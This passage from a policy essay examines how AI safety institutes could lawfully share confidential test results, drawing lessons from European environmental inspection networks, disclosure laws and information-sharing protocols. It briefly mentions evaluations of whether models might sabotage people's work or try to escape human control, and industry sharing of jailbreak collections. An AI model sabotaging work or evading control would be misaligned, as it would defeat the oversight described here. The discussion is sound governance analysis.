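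Readers of a public version also lose the uncertainty expressed in the original. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but it made the finding look more certain than it was.

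The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Someone who had read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

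METR did negotiate one useful protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Partner institutes should also be told what has been left out, because a summary that doesn't mention its gaps is easy to mistake for a complete one.

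Anthropic's reasons deserve some weight. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives a few outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. This is better than giving nobody access, but everyone else has to trust the evaluators' judgment in a field with few agreed methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgments. A doctor can report a temperature without showing the thermometer because everyone agrees on how to take one, but AI testers don't yet agree on their methods in that way.

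A committee of the British Parliament has since asked to see the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. In its letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026), the company accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne 2026), arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asking for a copy by 11 December.

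Byrne is asking for the middle level of disclosure that the Canadian institute recommends for trusted bodies. His argument is good if the committee can keep the material secret, since a competitor gains nothing from a document it never sees. But every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and the AI institutes would have to overcome the same worry before a company let them share its secrets with each other.

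### Graded formats

An institute can write up one test at several levels of detail and choose a level for each recipient. For the hacking test, the levels might look like this:

| Format | What it contains | What a recipient can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline | "The model can break into some poorly protected systems without help" | Warn others and ask for more |
| Summary | The score and its margin of error, the method, the model version and settings, and a list of what is missing | Judge how strong the evidence is and compare it with other tests |
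| Full record | Every task, every instruction to the model and everything the model did | Repeat the test and look for mistakes |

The headline is quick to write and fairly safe to send, but the recipient has to trust the sender completely. The summary is probably the best format for partner institutes in most cases, because it contains nearly everything on the Canadian institute's minimum list and little that would help an attacker. The full record is necessary when a surprising result might be due to an error in the test.

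The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has worked on a similar scheme for biological risks, where the wrong detail could help someone make a weapon. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides test information into what the public may see, what should stay within trusted networks of experts and what should remain private. Information starts out restricted and moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe, which is the reverse of the Canadian default. This caution makes sense for biology, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it would be excessive for a test of how well a model translates.

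A trusted outsider can also vouch for a summary. Before the dispute over its autumn assessment, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether one of the company's models might sabotage people's work. METR read the unredacted text, and its published review covered both the argument and the redactions in the public version. An AI institute could do this for its partners. For instance, if a company let only AISI see a full record, AISI could tell the other nine members whether their summary was fair.

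### Labels that limit further sharing

A recipient also needs to know who else may see a document. Cybersecurity teams have a simple system for this, the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government body created in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks, has maintained a standard version since 2015. The current one, FIRST (2022), has four labels:

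- Red is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- Amber is for people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green is for the recipient's wider professional community, but not for publication.
- Clear is for anyone.

A detailed jailbreak would be red, and a summary of the weakness might be amber under the stricter rule. A scoring method could be green or clear. The labels suit an informal network because they need no treaty or new office, and officials can learn them in a few minutes.

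FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows to get explicit permission from the source. This is originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. With AI tests, the originator is often a company. If a developer lends AISI an unreleased model on condition that AISI keeps the results internal, AISI can't send them to Singapore under any label until the developer agrees.

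The labels are not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws, according to a statement by FIRST quoted in HKCERT's *New traffic light protocol standard released after five years*. A journalist's request might therefore bring out a document marked red, unless the law protects it in some other way. The labels also restrict who may read a document, but not how readers may use it. An official at the EU AI Office could respect a red label and still use the contents to decide which company to investigate.

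### What companies already tell each other

AI companies have dealt with some of these problems among themselves. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, as the forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The participants have been Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

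The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into a company and steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum states in its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. Competitors therefore already exchange the kind of red-team findings that governments hesitate to share.

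They can do so partly because the agreement limits how recipients use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats and designing safety tests. A company that learns of a rival's weakness may fix the same weakness in its own model, but it may not use the information in a sales pitch. The AI institutes could adopt a similar list to restrict how information is used, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not do.

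Outsiders can't tell how well the scheme works, because the association publishes no figures on how much the firms shared or how quickly they acted on what they learned. The association calls the first year promising and credits the exchanges with concrete improvements at member firms, but it has an interest in showing that voluntary arrangements are enough. None of the six firms is Chinese, so Chinese developers may never hear about a jailbreak that also works on their models.

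Governments are also outside the scheme, although the Frontier Model Forum is exploring how to share some information with them. If an institute finds a jailbreak and tells the developer, the developer can pass it to five competitors under the agreement, and the institute's own partners abroad might be the last to hear about it.

### Whether sharing makes companies withhold

The main practical objection to sharing is that it could leave the institutes with fewer test results. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to accept voluntary testing if they know that the results will be passed on. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that information sharing in its own field quickly loses value when participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or harm to their business. The Forum is an association of the companies concerned, but the incentive is real, because a manager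 who expects a test result to reach a foreign regulator has good reason to ask for a narrower test.

Companies can also refuse altogether. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing. The British government said in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that AISI still has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before their release. The episode isn't evidence that sharing with foreign partners puts companies off.

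Supporters of sharing reply that companies gain from it too. Thurnherr argues that when institutes use common methods, developers don't face conflicting demands. If Britain, Japan and Canada each want a different hacking test, a company has to prepare for three tests instead of one. Adan and colleagues add that sharing results keeps institutes informed even when only some of them have access to a model.

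This reply works better for methods than for results. Sharing a method has almost no downside for a company, but sharing a result saves it work only if the other institutes accept that result instead of running their own test. The saving is also small if the company could have refused the other requests, and most members can't insist on a test. The saving is larger with the EU AI Office, which can insist, so a company might willingly let AISI send the Office a result that made a second test unnecessary. It would be less willing if the same result could start an investigation.

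An institute can reduce the conflict by agreeing on terms with the company before a test begins. The terms could give every member the headline on the day of release and named institutes the summary a week later, and require the company's consent before the institute shares the full record. The institute should also reserve the right to warn partners at once about a serious danger, because a company has the strongest reason to refuse permission when the finding is worst.

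## Finding a lawful way to pass on confidential information

An AI institute may break the law or a contract by sending a test result to a colleague, even one it trusts. Environmental inspectors have cooperated across borders for decades through networks that no treaty created, but most of what is known to have moved through those networks was general knowledge. For confidential matters, inspectors mainly relied on a law that required them to cooperate, or they could go through the police. Their experience therefore doesn't show that AI institutes could share confidential information on personal trust alone.

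### What the inspectors told each other

An Irish inspector who tells a Dutch colleague that exporters like to hide broken televisions behind a front row of working ones is sharing general experience. But if the inspector says that a certain Dublin firm has a container due in Rotterdam on Tuesday and that prosecutors are preparing a case, a leak could warn the suspect or damage an innocent firm, and data protection law may restrict who can receive the name.

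Participants in IMPEL's waste project of 2012 and 2013 mostly shared experience. IMPEL reported that they used the project's online platform to discuss how to plan inspections and arrange visits, and to upload their results. The newsletter carried case studies, such as the return of polluted plastics from Malaysia to the Netherlands and Belgium. IMPEL published the inspection results as national totals, and the intended readers included the European Parliament and campaign groups. One participant praised the projects for helping inspectors find direct contacts in other authorities.

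Regulators almost certainly shared some information about named firms as well, including suspects. In IMPEL's 2013 survey, 90 per cent of respondents concentrated on specific operators, and inspectors on exchange visits went to companies together. But the published accounts don't describe a regular exchange of such names, and respondents to the same survey wanted better exchange of sensitive information.

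Network contacts did help with live cases. Smith and Klaas (2015), in *Networks and NGOs Relevant to Fighting Environmental Crime*, draw on researcher Grant Pink's interviews with senior managers of enforcement agencies. The managers valued their contacts when an investigation crossed a border and they had to deal with witnesses or make inquiries abroad. A contact tells an investigator whom to ask and probably gets a quicker answer, but a witness's statement still has to come through a channel that a court will accept.

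Those channels worked badly. The researcher Toine Spapens found that systematic sharing of information about cross-border environmental crime was "random at best" (cited in Farmer, Mitsilegas and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluation of the strengths, weaknesses, threats and opportunities associated with EU efforts*). Spapens blamed practical constraints more than legal ones. Police officers saw foreign requests as extra work, and even a simple request might have to pass through several agencies or ministries. Some authorities didn't tell their foreign colleagues about cases because they wanted to avoid the work that would follow.

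Other evidence in the same study suggests the law is more to blame. Many participants at an international meeting of environmental enforcement chiefs named confidentiality laws and similar rules as a main obstacle, although they were talking about sharing between agencies within one country. Investigators in another survey complained of both legal restrictions and a lack of clear rules. These findings are reasonably consistent, since a lawful route can exist and still be so slow or unclear that officials don't bother with it. The title of IMPEL's *Underused Information Exchange Mechanisms in Case of Dealing with Illegal Waste* (2020), part of a project linking Europe and Asia, suggests the problem persisted.

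### The law behind IMPEL's waste work

Article 50 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1013/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) gave waste inspectors a legal duty to cooperate, which the AI institutes lack. Each state had to name the permanent staff responsible, and the European Commission circulated the list. A state could also take action against a suspect on its own territory at another state's request. IMPEL says its waste enforcement is based on this regulation, and it gave the duty to cooperate as the reason for the joint inspections and exchanges of 2012 and 2013.

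The regulation implements the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on hazardous waste, within the EU, as the convention's *European Network for the Implementation and Enforcement of environmental Law (IMPEL)* notes. The regulation also told member states to cooperate with the convention's other parties where appropriate, including by exchanging information.

This system routinely produces information about named firms. A company that wants to export hazardous waste must first notify the authorities and get their consent, so officials in both countries receive papers that identify the exporter and the receiving plant. Since May 2026 the EU has required companies to do this electronically. Authorities can now see shipment data immediately, according to the European Commission's *New Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS platform go live* (2026). No comparable file on an unreleased AI model goes to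 several governments.

Informal cooperation did, however, come before the explicit duty in Article 50, and may have helped to make the case for it. IMPEL's joint waste projects began in 2003, but Article 50, which an IMPEL report called "new and important", took effect only in July 2007. By then, thirteen member states had worked together on inspections in large seaports, in a project that IMPEL set up partly to improve the exchange of information. Even so, these inspectors were all enforcing the same law, an earlier EU regulation on waste shipments from 1993.

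The European Union replaced the 2006 regulation with a more specific one in 2024, evidently because lawmakers thought thirty years of informal contacts were not enough. States must now exchange relevant information on shipments, operators and facilities. A new enforcement group, with up to three representatives from each state, shares intelligence on "general trends" and risk assessments at least once a year. The Commission can inspect suspicious shipments itself and must keep those inspections confidential.

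The enforcement group is still a poor place to discuss a live case. More than fifty people attended its first meeting, in Warsaw, including representatives of transport companies as well as police, customs officers and judicial authorities, as eucrim's *Waste Shipment Enforcement Group Launched* reports.

A later IMPEL project, SWEAP, did set out to exchange more sensitive material. Slides from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), which led the project, list "nominal data exchange" among its aims, meaning the exchange of names of people or firms. Olley (2025), in *Enforcement Actions*, summarises the project's results from 2018 to 2024, including 90,000 inspections, 134 officers on exchanges and 15 intelligence products, but gives no figure for exchanges of names. These may have happened without being reported, since officials would have good reason not to publicise them, but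 they can't be cited as proof that an informal network handled confidential intelligence.

### Police channels

Sensitive cases could go through INTERPOL, the international police organisation, whose services include specialised databases and secure channels between police forces. *Directory of Environmental Law Enforcement Networks* (Van Den Brink and Pink, 2015) describes more than fifty networks and credits the environmental ones with sharing practices, procedures, legislation and training.

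One of these databases holds criminal intelligence on organised crime, including environmental crime. More than 137 countries take part, according to INTERPOL's *Our response to environmental crime*, and INTERPOL also brings investigators from different countries together to discuss cases. Outsiders can also pass information about environmental crime to law enforcement using the Ecomessage, a standard form included in INTERPOL's *Practical Guidelines*.

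Europol, the EU's police agency, plays a similar role in Europe. It is the secretariat for EnviCrimeNet, an informal network of environmental crime investigators founded in 2011, whose aims include joint investigations and shared risk assessments. Farmer and colleagues report that member states often use Europol's infrastructure to communicate with each other without involving Europol. This is perhaps the closest environmental parallel to what the AI institutes want, because officials deal directly with each other over a secure system. But Europol, which built and runs that system, is a formal organisation with its own legal basis.

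AI institutes can't simply borrow these police channels. A developer is not a criminal suspect just because its model is good at breaking into computers. The channels would suit a case in which somebody had used the model for an attack.

### What INECE really exchanged

INECE is the better test of whether networks can share confidential information without a law, because it is not based on a common regulation. Smith and Klaas note that its conferences and workshops serve an open membership that includes journalists and businesses, and that the public can search its online databases.

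No sensible investigator would name a suspect in front of that group. Two inspectors who met at an INECE conference could have talked privately afterwards without leaving a record. The available evidence on INECE supports only the narrower conclusion that people can share methods and find colleagues across the world without a legal duty to do so, as the AI institutes already can.

### Memoranda of understanding

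The AI institutes have four main ways to pass on confidential information, and a memorandum of understanding is the easiest to get. It can name contacts, set a deadline for answering requests and record how each side will protect what it receives. But it can't permit something that national law forbids, or release an institute from its contract with a company.

In 2017 IMPEL signed a collaboration agreement with EnviCrimeNet and the European network of environmental prosecutors. IMPEL's *EU Environmental Enforcement Networks sign collaboration agreement* (2017) calls it "a clear signal of intent". The three networks wanted to improve knowledge of the law, make cooperation easier and align their strategies where possible. The announcement does not mention confidential case files.

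The United Kingdom and the United States signed the best-known memorandum between AI institutes on 1 April 2024. They planned a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to exchange staff and share information about models' capabilities and risks. Using a public model was prudent because neither institute needed a company's permission to show it to the other.

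A broader technology memorandum followed in September 2025, under which the two institutes would work together on measurement and on understanding the most advanced models. It had no legal force either, and in December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended it during a trade dispute. Testers can keep talking during such a suspension, but they may hesitate to send anything sensitive until they know their governments' positions.

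### Disclosure gateways

Laws that let a regulator demand information often forbid its staff to pass it on. An exception to this ban is called a disclosure gateway. In Britain, for instance, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets competition and consumer authorities send certain information to counterparts abroad after considering factors such as how serious the case is. In the United States, the SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, share confidential material with foreign law enforcement bodies that promise in writing to protect it.

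Unlike a memorandum, a gateway gives officials legal protection. But lawmakers write each gateway for particular recipients and purposes, so information about fraud may pass through a gateway that is closed to information about a dangerous but lawful product. Gateways can also expire. Congress has renewed the SAFE WEB Act twice, most recently until September 2027.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain under the Act, but allows them to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers, so a cautious lawyer in Brussels could conclude that they don't qualify, though a more generous one might accept an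 institute that advises regulators at home. The Commission could settle the question by publishing its interpretation, but it would still need a confidentiality arrangement with each partner.

The gateway also governs only what Brussels may send. A British tester who wants to send something to Brussels has to look at British law and at AISI's agreements. AISI is part of a government department and gets access to unreleased models by agreement, so what it may share depends mostly on those agreements and on the general law of confidence. A new gateway would add little for AISI unless Parliament also gave it powers to demand information.

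Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a path on which companies would have to share safety test results with government, and regulators could eventually decide whether a model might be released. Institutes with those powers would have more to tell each other, but they would probably also face stricter secrecy rules, as other regulators do. Any law that creates the powers should therefore include, from the start, a gateway for sharing information with partner institutes.

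### The company's consent

Consent is the most direct way to pass on information that a company owns. If the developer agrees to let AISI send a summary to Singapore, most of the legal difficulty disappears. The developer can make its consent as narrow as it likes, for example by limiting it to one document and two named readers.

In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the American institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback on safety, so the companies knew that one foreign partner would be involved. NIST did not mention the network's other members in its announcement, and it did not publish the agreements.

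The weakness of relying on a company's permission is that the company can refuse, or take so long to answer that the information loses its value. It also can't give permission on behalf of others. Suppose a test used an unrepaired flaw in another firm's software. The AI developer may be happy for partners to see the full record, but the software firm would have reasons to object.

Waste inspectors are in a much stronger position than the AI institutes. Under the 2006 regulation, they could check documents and waste at the point of origin, at the border or at the destination. An exporter who disliked what the Irish told the Dutch could not stop them from inspecting the next container, whereas an AI developer that feels betrayed can usually withhold its next model. This difference in powers matters more than the lack of a treaty. Even a treaty that required the institutes to share everything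 they held would do little good if companies responded by giving them less.

The EU AI Office is the body most like the environmental inspectors. The AI Act lets the Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines. The Commission doesn't need consent to obtain information, but Article 78 limits what it can do with that information.

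### Originator control

Under originator control, the principle behind the Traffic Light Protocol's labels, whoever shares information decides who else may receive it. This allows cautious first disclosures that might not otherwise happen, because AISI can show Canada's institute a result without worrying that nine governments will have it within days.

Requiring the originator's consent causes the most trouble when the recipient needs to act. Suppose Canada's institute learns in confidence from AISI that a model can break into a common type of hospital software. It can't warn the hospitals until AISI agrees, and AISI may first have to ask the company. The originator can reduce this problem by attaching a sentence that the recipient may pass on freely, such as a warning to install a certain update. Institutes should also agree in advance on how quickly the originator must answer requests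 for consent.

A promise between institutes also can't override a court order or a freedom-of-information law, but written terms can help. British law has an exemption for confidential information from another state, and it treats information as confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain obtained it require that. A memorandum or covering letter can set those terms. Officials must still weigh the public interest, so the exemption doesn't guarantee secrecy. Under the EU's similar rules on access to documents, an institution that holds someone else's document normally consults the author when it is unclear whether an exception applies, but the author has no general veto.

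One exemption in American disclosure law protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. But a score that US CAISI calculates itself may not count as obtained from anyone, even if it reveals a good deal about the company's model. Government laboratories can avoid this problem by using a type of cooperative research agreement that allows them to withhold certain commercially sensitive results for up to five years. A foreign institute that sends its own findings to Washington should therefore ask which exemption would cover them, because marking them "confidential" is not enough.

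### Two other informal arrangements

Securities regulators have dealt with these problems more thoroughly than environmental inspectors have. Their international association, IOSCO, created a multilateral memorandum in 2002 that now has more than 120 signatories. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator that wants to sign must first show that its national law lets it obtain certain records, such as those of banks and brokers, and send them to foreign regulators. Other regulators check this before IOSCO admits the applicant.

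This screening prevents the most common failure of a memorandum, in which an agency promises help that its own law forbids. Early on, IOSCO kept a separate list of regulators that lacked the necessary powers but had committed to seeking them, and some countries changed their laws in order to join. The memorandum also limits how the recipient may use information and requires it to tell the sender about any legal demand to disclose it. Signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 in 2016. Growth in membership explains part of the increase, and the number of requests doesn't show how good the answers were, but regulators probably wouldn't keep asking if they got nothing back.

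The AI institutes could not meet IOSCO's standard, because most of them can't compel a company to produce anything. They could borrow the screening and change the questions. Each member would explain in writing:

- whether it can keep a foreign partner's information out of reach of a freedom-of-information request;
- which other agencies at home could demand the information;
- whose permission it needs before it sends a company's information abroad.

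A government lawyer would need perhaps a few weeks to prepare the answers, and a British tester would then know what happens to a document after it reaches Seoul or Brussels. A country with a poor answer could still take part in work on methods while it tried to improve its law.

Privacy regulators chose a more modest arrangement. In 2015, eight authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and the United States, launched a secure tool called GPEN Alert. It belongs to the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, which has many more than eight members. An authority can use the tool to tell others that it is looking into a company and to find out whether they are too. If two authorities find a common interest, they arrange any exchange of evidence separately, under their own laws.

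An AI version could list which institute has tested which model and for what, with a contact person for each entry. That would prevent some duplicated work without revealing any results. An entry for an unreleased model could be sensitive because it would disclose that the model exists, so the institutes could list released models straight away and add others on the day of release. Unlike IOSCO's memorandum, the list would need no change in anybody's powers, and the institutes could probably have it running within months.

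### A request from Nairobi

Suppose US CAISI tests an American company's new model two weeks before its release, and the model breaks into 40 of 100 flawed programs. An official in Nairobi hears that the model is coming and asks CAISI for the result. The official wants to warn payment companies, because millions of Kenyans keep money on their phones.

Kenya's membership of the AI institutes network gives the official someone to call but no right to an answer. The American tester first has to check US CAISI's agreement with the company. If it allows results to be shared only with the British institute, or doesn't mention foreign partners, the tester needs the company's consent. The tester also faces a personal risk, because the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority, and those convicted lose their jobs. A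 tester who isn't sure whether an unreleased model's score falls under the Act will sensibly ask a lawyer before replying.

The company may worry that the score will reach a competitor and that the news will come out before the launch. US CAISI could therefore propose sharing only a one-sentence warning that a model with strong hacking skills will be on sale in two weeks and that payment companies should install outstanding security updates before then. The company has less reason to refuse this than to refuse sharing the score, and the warning is nearly as useful to the payment companies as the score would be.

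The Kenyan side then has to say what it can protect. Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 has exceptions for national security and commercial interests, but the public interest can outweigh them. An exchange of letters could name who may read the warning, allow it to be passed to payment companies, and prohibit any mention of the developer before release. This might take a day if Kenya has already answered the screening questions, but if the lawyers have to start from nothing, the model will probably be on sale before they finish.

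A Japanese request would go more smoothly at some of these steps. Japan has its own AI institute, and in October 2025 it signed a technology memorandum with the United States that provides for their AI institutes to work together. The American tester would know whom to deal with and would have more confidence in how Japan handles secrets. But the company would still have to consent, so Japan could get the same refusal as Kenya.

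If the company refuses, the Kenyan official still has options. The company can brief Kenya directly on how its model performed, which it might prefer because it would control the wording. AISI may have tested the same model under an agreement with broader terms. From the day of release, anyone can test the public version, although attackers will have it by then too.

The request would probably fail if an American security agency had done the test and classified the result. Neither the company's consent nor a memorandum between institutes can declassify it. The official in Nairobi would then have to go through diplomatic or intelligence channels, and US CAISI might not be free to confirm that the result exists.

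## Agreeing on common methods of inspection and testing

Even when an institute can lawfully send a test result abroad, the recipient can't do much with it without knowing how the sender ran the test. Environmental inspectors had a similar problem in the 1990s. If one country reported that it had inspected 90 per cent of its factories and another reported 30 per cent, the difference might only have been that the first counted paperwork checks as inspections. IMPEL's members wrote common criteria for inspections in 1997, and over the next thirteen years the EU put the main ideas into binding law.

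### From working paper to law

In 1996 the European Commission proposed EU guidelines to reduce the wide differences in how countries inspected industry. In October 1997 the Council, where national governments meet, asked the Commission to base its proposal on IMPEL's work. IMPEL finished its general principles the next month. By June 1999 it had added papers on how often to inspect, companies that monitor their own emissions, and planning and reporting, as IMPEL's *Minimum Criteria of Inspections* records.

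The central criterion was that every authority should have an inspection plan. According to IMPEL's *Planning and Reporting of Inspections* (1999), the plan had to specify the area, period and types of installation it covered, and when the authority would revise it. Afterwards, the authority should report what it had done compared with the plan.

The 1999 paper also explained how to draw up a plan. An authority lists its factories, decides how often each kind needs a visit and works out how much time its inspectors have. Suppose ten inspectors each work 200 days a year and spend half that time on permits, training and court cases. That leaves 1,000 working days for inspection. If the authority keeps 200 of those days free for complaints and accidents, and each visit takes four days including the report, it can make 200 visits. If its factories need 260, it has to ask for more staff or visit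 the safest ones less often.

The EU took up these ideas in April 2001 in a non-binding recommendation. The European Parliament and Council's *Recommendation providing for minimum criteria for environmental inspections in the Member States* (2001) acknowledges IMPEL's 1997 paper in its preamble. The Recommendation covered all sites that needed a permit under EU law for their emissions or waste, whereas the minimum in IMPEL's 1999 paper was large industrial plants and sites with a risk of major accidents. It asked countries to have public inspection plans for their whole territory and to give inspectors a legal right of access to sites and information. It also asked authorities to publish their reports within two months of a visit and to investigate serious accidents. It set no minimum number of visits.

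The European Parliament's environment committee had wanted a directive, which member states must carry out, according to CORDIS's *MEPs insists on Directive for environmental inspections*. The compromise was a non-binding text that the Commission would review, with a directive as a possible next step. Hedemann-Robinson's *Environmental Inspections and the EU* attributes this weaker result to resistance from several governments, and adds that giving IMPEL a central role favoured consensus and voluntary participation.

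### What went wrong with the voluntary version

The European Commission's *Communication on the review of Recommendation 2001/331/EC* (2007) found that almost all member states had carried out part of the Recommendation, but only a few had carried out all of it. Inspections still differed widely between countries. Some countries blamed a lack of staff and money, and governments gave inspections very different political priority.

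Countries had understood the same words differently, which caused part of the trouble. The Recommendation defined "inspection" broadly, to include checking a company's records and monitoring its effects on the environment. Some countries counted only direct checks at the site, so nobody could compare the share of factories that each country had inspected.

The term "inspection plan" had no definition. The Commission meant a document setting priorities, but many countries produced a list of factories to visit. Some then refused to publish the list because it would warn the factories. The Commission responded by separating the two, so that an authority could publish its priorities and keep the list of visits private.

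The Commission decided that the general criteria were too broad to turn into legal duties. It proposed clarifying them and putting more precise, binding rules into the laws for particular industries. It cited the EU's law on major industrial accidents, which already required at least one site inspection a year. Hedemann-Robinson is surprised that the Commission didn't want to make the general criteria binding too, since he thinks countries had neglected them in large part because they were voluntary. The Commission's approach still seems reasonable, because a duty to have a "plan" would have achieved little while governments disagreed about what counted as one.

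The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 introduced binding rules for large industrial plants. It entered into force in January 2011 and gave countries two years to write most of its new provisions into national law, as IMPEL's *IED Inspections* (2013) explains. Article 23 required inspections to examine the full range of a plant's environmental effects and obliged companies to help inspectors visit, take samples and gather information.

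The directive also required authorities to visit the riskiest plants at least once a year and the safest at least once every three years. If they found a serious breach of a permit, they had to return within six months. The Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Environmental Protection Agency Act 1992* (1992) shows that Ireland copied these intervals into national law. The Irish EPA's *Site visits* reports 244 inspections at 192 licensed sites in the first quarter of 2024.

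Once these rules were law, the Commission could take a government to court for ignoring them. The numerical limits also made a breach easier to prove, since a four-year gap between inspections clearly exceeds a three-year limit. Hedemann-Robinson contrasts the directive with the EU's general waste law, which requires only "appropriate periodic inspections". A government can defend almost any schedule under that wording.

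IMPEL's members continued to work together informally after the directive. They exchanged experience on applying Article 23 and produced the *Step by step guidance for IED Inspections* (2013), which drew on the network's earlier planning guides. This history is good evidence that an informal network can write methods that lawmakers later use. It is weaker evidence that shared methods change much on their own, since the Commission still found large differences six years after the Recommendation.

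### The IMPEL Review Initiative

IMPEL's members also wanted to know how inspectorates worked in practice. At a meeting in Helsinki in December 1999, they asked for a voluntary scheme in which inspectors from several countries would visit an inspectorate and advise it. They called it the IMPEL Review Initiative.

The designers tried to make it safe to volunteer as a host. The host helped choose the reviewers, agreed the scope with them and controlled who saw the report. The reviewers' findings were not to lead to legal proceedings against the host's country. That assurance mattered because the European Commission, which can start such proceedings, was a member of IMPEL.

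A review followed these steps, which IMPEL (2004) describes in its account of the trial:

1. The team leader visited the host a few weeks in advance to agree the scope, the team and the documents to prepare.
2. About five senior regulators from different countries spent a week with the host. They discussed ten subjects, from its legal powers and funding to training, inspection procedures and public reporting.
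3. The team compared views and wrote a draft report before leaving, so that the host could discuss it with them in person.
4. The finished report went only to the host, which decided whether to release it.

The questionnaire guided the conversation, and IMPEL insisted that the review was not an audit. Where possible, the leader picked some reviewers from inspectorates that were due to be reviewed next or had already been reviewed. In the trial, the hosts paid for travel and for someone to write the report, then recovered much of the cost from the Commission.

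The first review was a short test of the method in February 2001 at a county inspectorate in Nykøbing Falster, Denmark. Reviews followed in Mannheim in October 2001, in Wexford, Brussels, Douai and Zwolle in 2002, and in Santiago de Compostela in March 2003.

In Denmark, the reviewers liked the twice-yearly joint inspections, in which an inspector looked at a colleague's factories with fresh eyes. They also found that the inspectorate didn't know it would probably have to supply information to the Danish government under the new Recommendation. In Santiago, they advised the Galician inspectorate to reconsider whether it had enough staff and to write a memorandum of understanding with the authorities that issued permits. Inspectors from other countries later lectured on two courses for the Galician staff.

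Across the seven reviews, IMPEL concluded that very different national arrangements seemed to meet the basic requirements of EU law, but it also found common weaknesses. Many inspectorates judged themselves only by how much work they did and how well they kept to their plans, while some also looked at the effect on the environment. Some regional inspectorates had no formal way of giving their national government the data it owed the EU. Inspectors in some countries struggled with technical guidance available only in English.

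These favourable conclusions rest on limited checking. In Denmark the team had less than three days and didn't look for evidence to support what the inspectorate told it. In the longer reviews, teams read a sample of permits and procedures and asked companies for their views, but IMPEL acknowledged that the teams could do little more to confirm claims of good performance.

Inspectorates also volunteered to host the reviews. Hedemann-Robinson lists Belgium, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom as the countries the Commission rated highly in 2007, and an inspectorate in each had hosted a review by then. The reviews may have helped, but most of the Commission's information came from 2002 and 2003, when some of these reviews had only just taken place and others had not yet happened. More likely, countries with good inspectorates were more willing to invite reviewers.

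The clearest benefit of the reviews was learning. France and Ireland used ideas from their reviews in new systems, and participants said the reviewers gained as much as the hosts. The lessons spread less well to other countries. In 2004 IMPEL had no evidence that those countries had added good practices from the reviews to their training, and it proposed publishing a regular digest of these practices.

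IMPEL had less success in turning such comparisons into scores. In September 2005, 25 people from 20 countries met in Copenhagen to find common measures of an inspectorate's quality. They listed many, including staff turnover and the number of successful appeals against decisions, but found it difficult to compare authorities, according to IMPEL's *Benchmarking on Quality Parameters for Environmental Inspectorates* (2005).

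### What the AI institutes agreed in 2026

The AI institutes are roughly where IMPEL was in the late 1990s. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement on evaluations, which AISI sets out. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and check the records for errors. They should state how uncertain the result is, report each test separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also choose whether to test a model at its best or in ordinary use, and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

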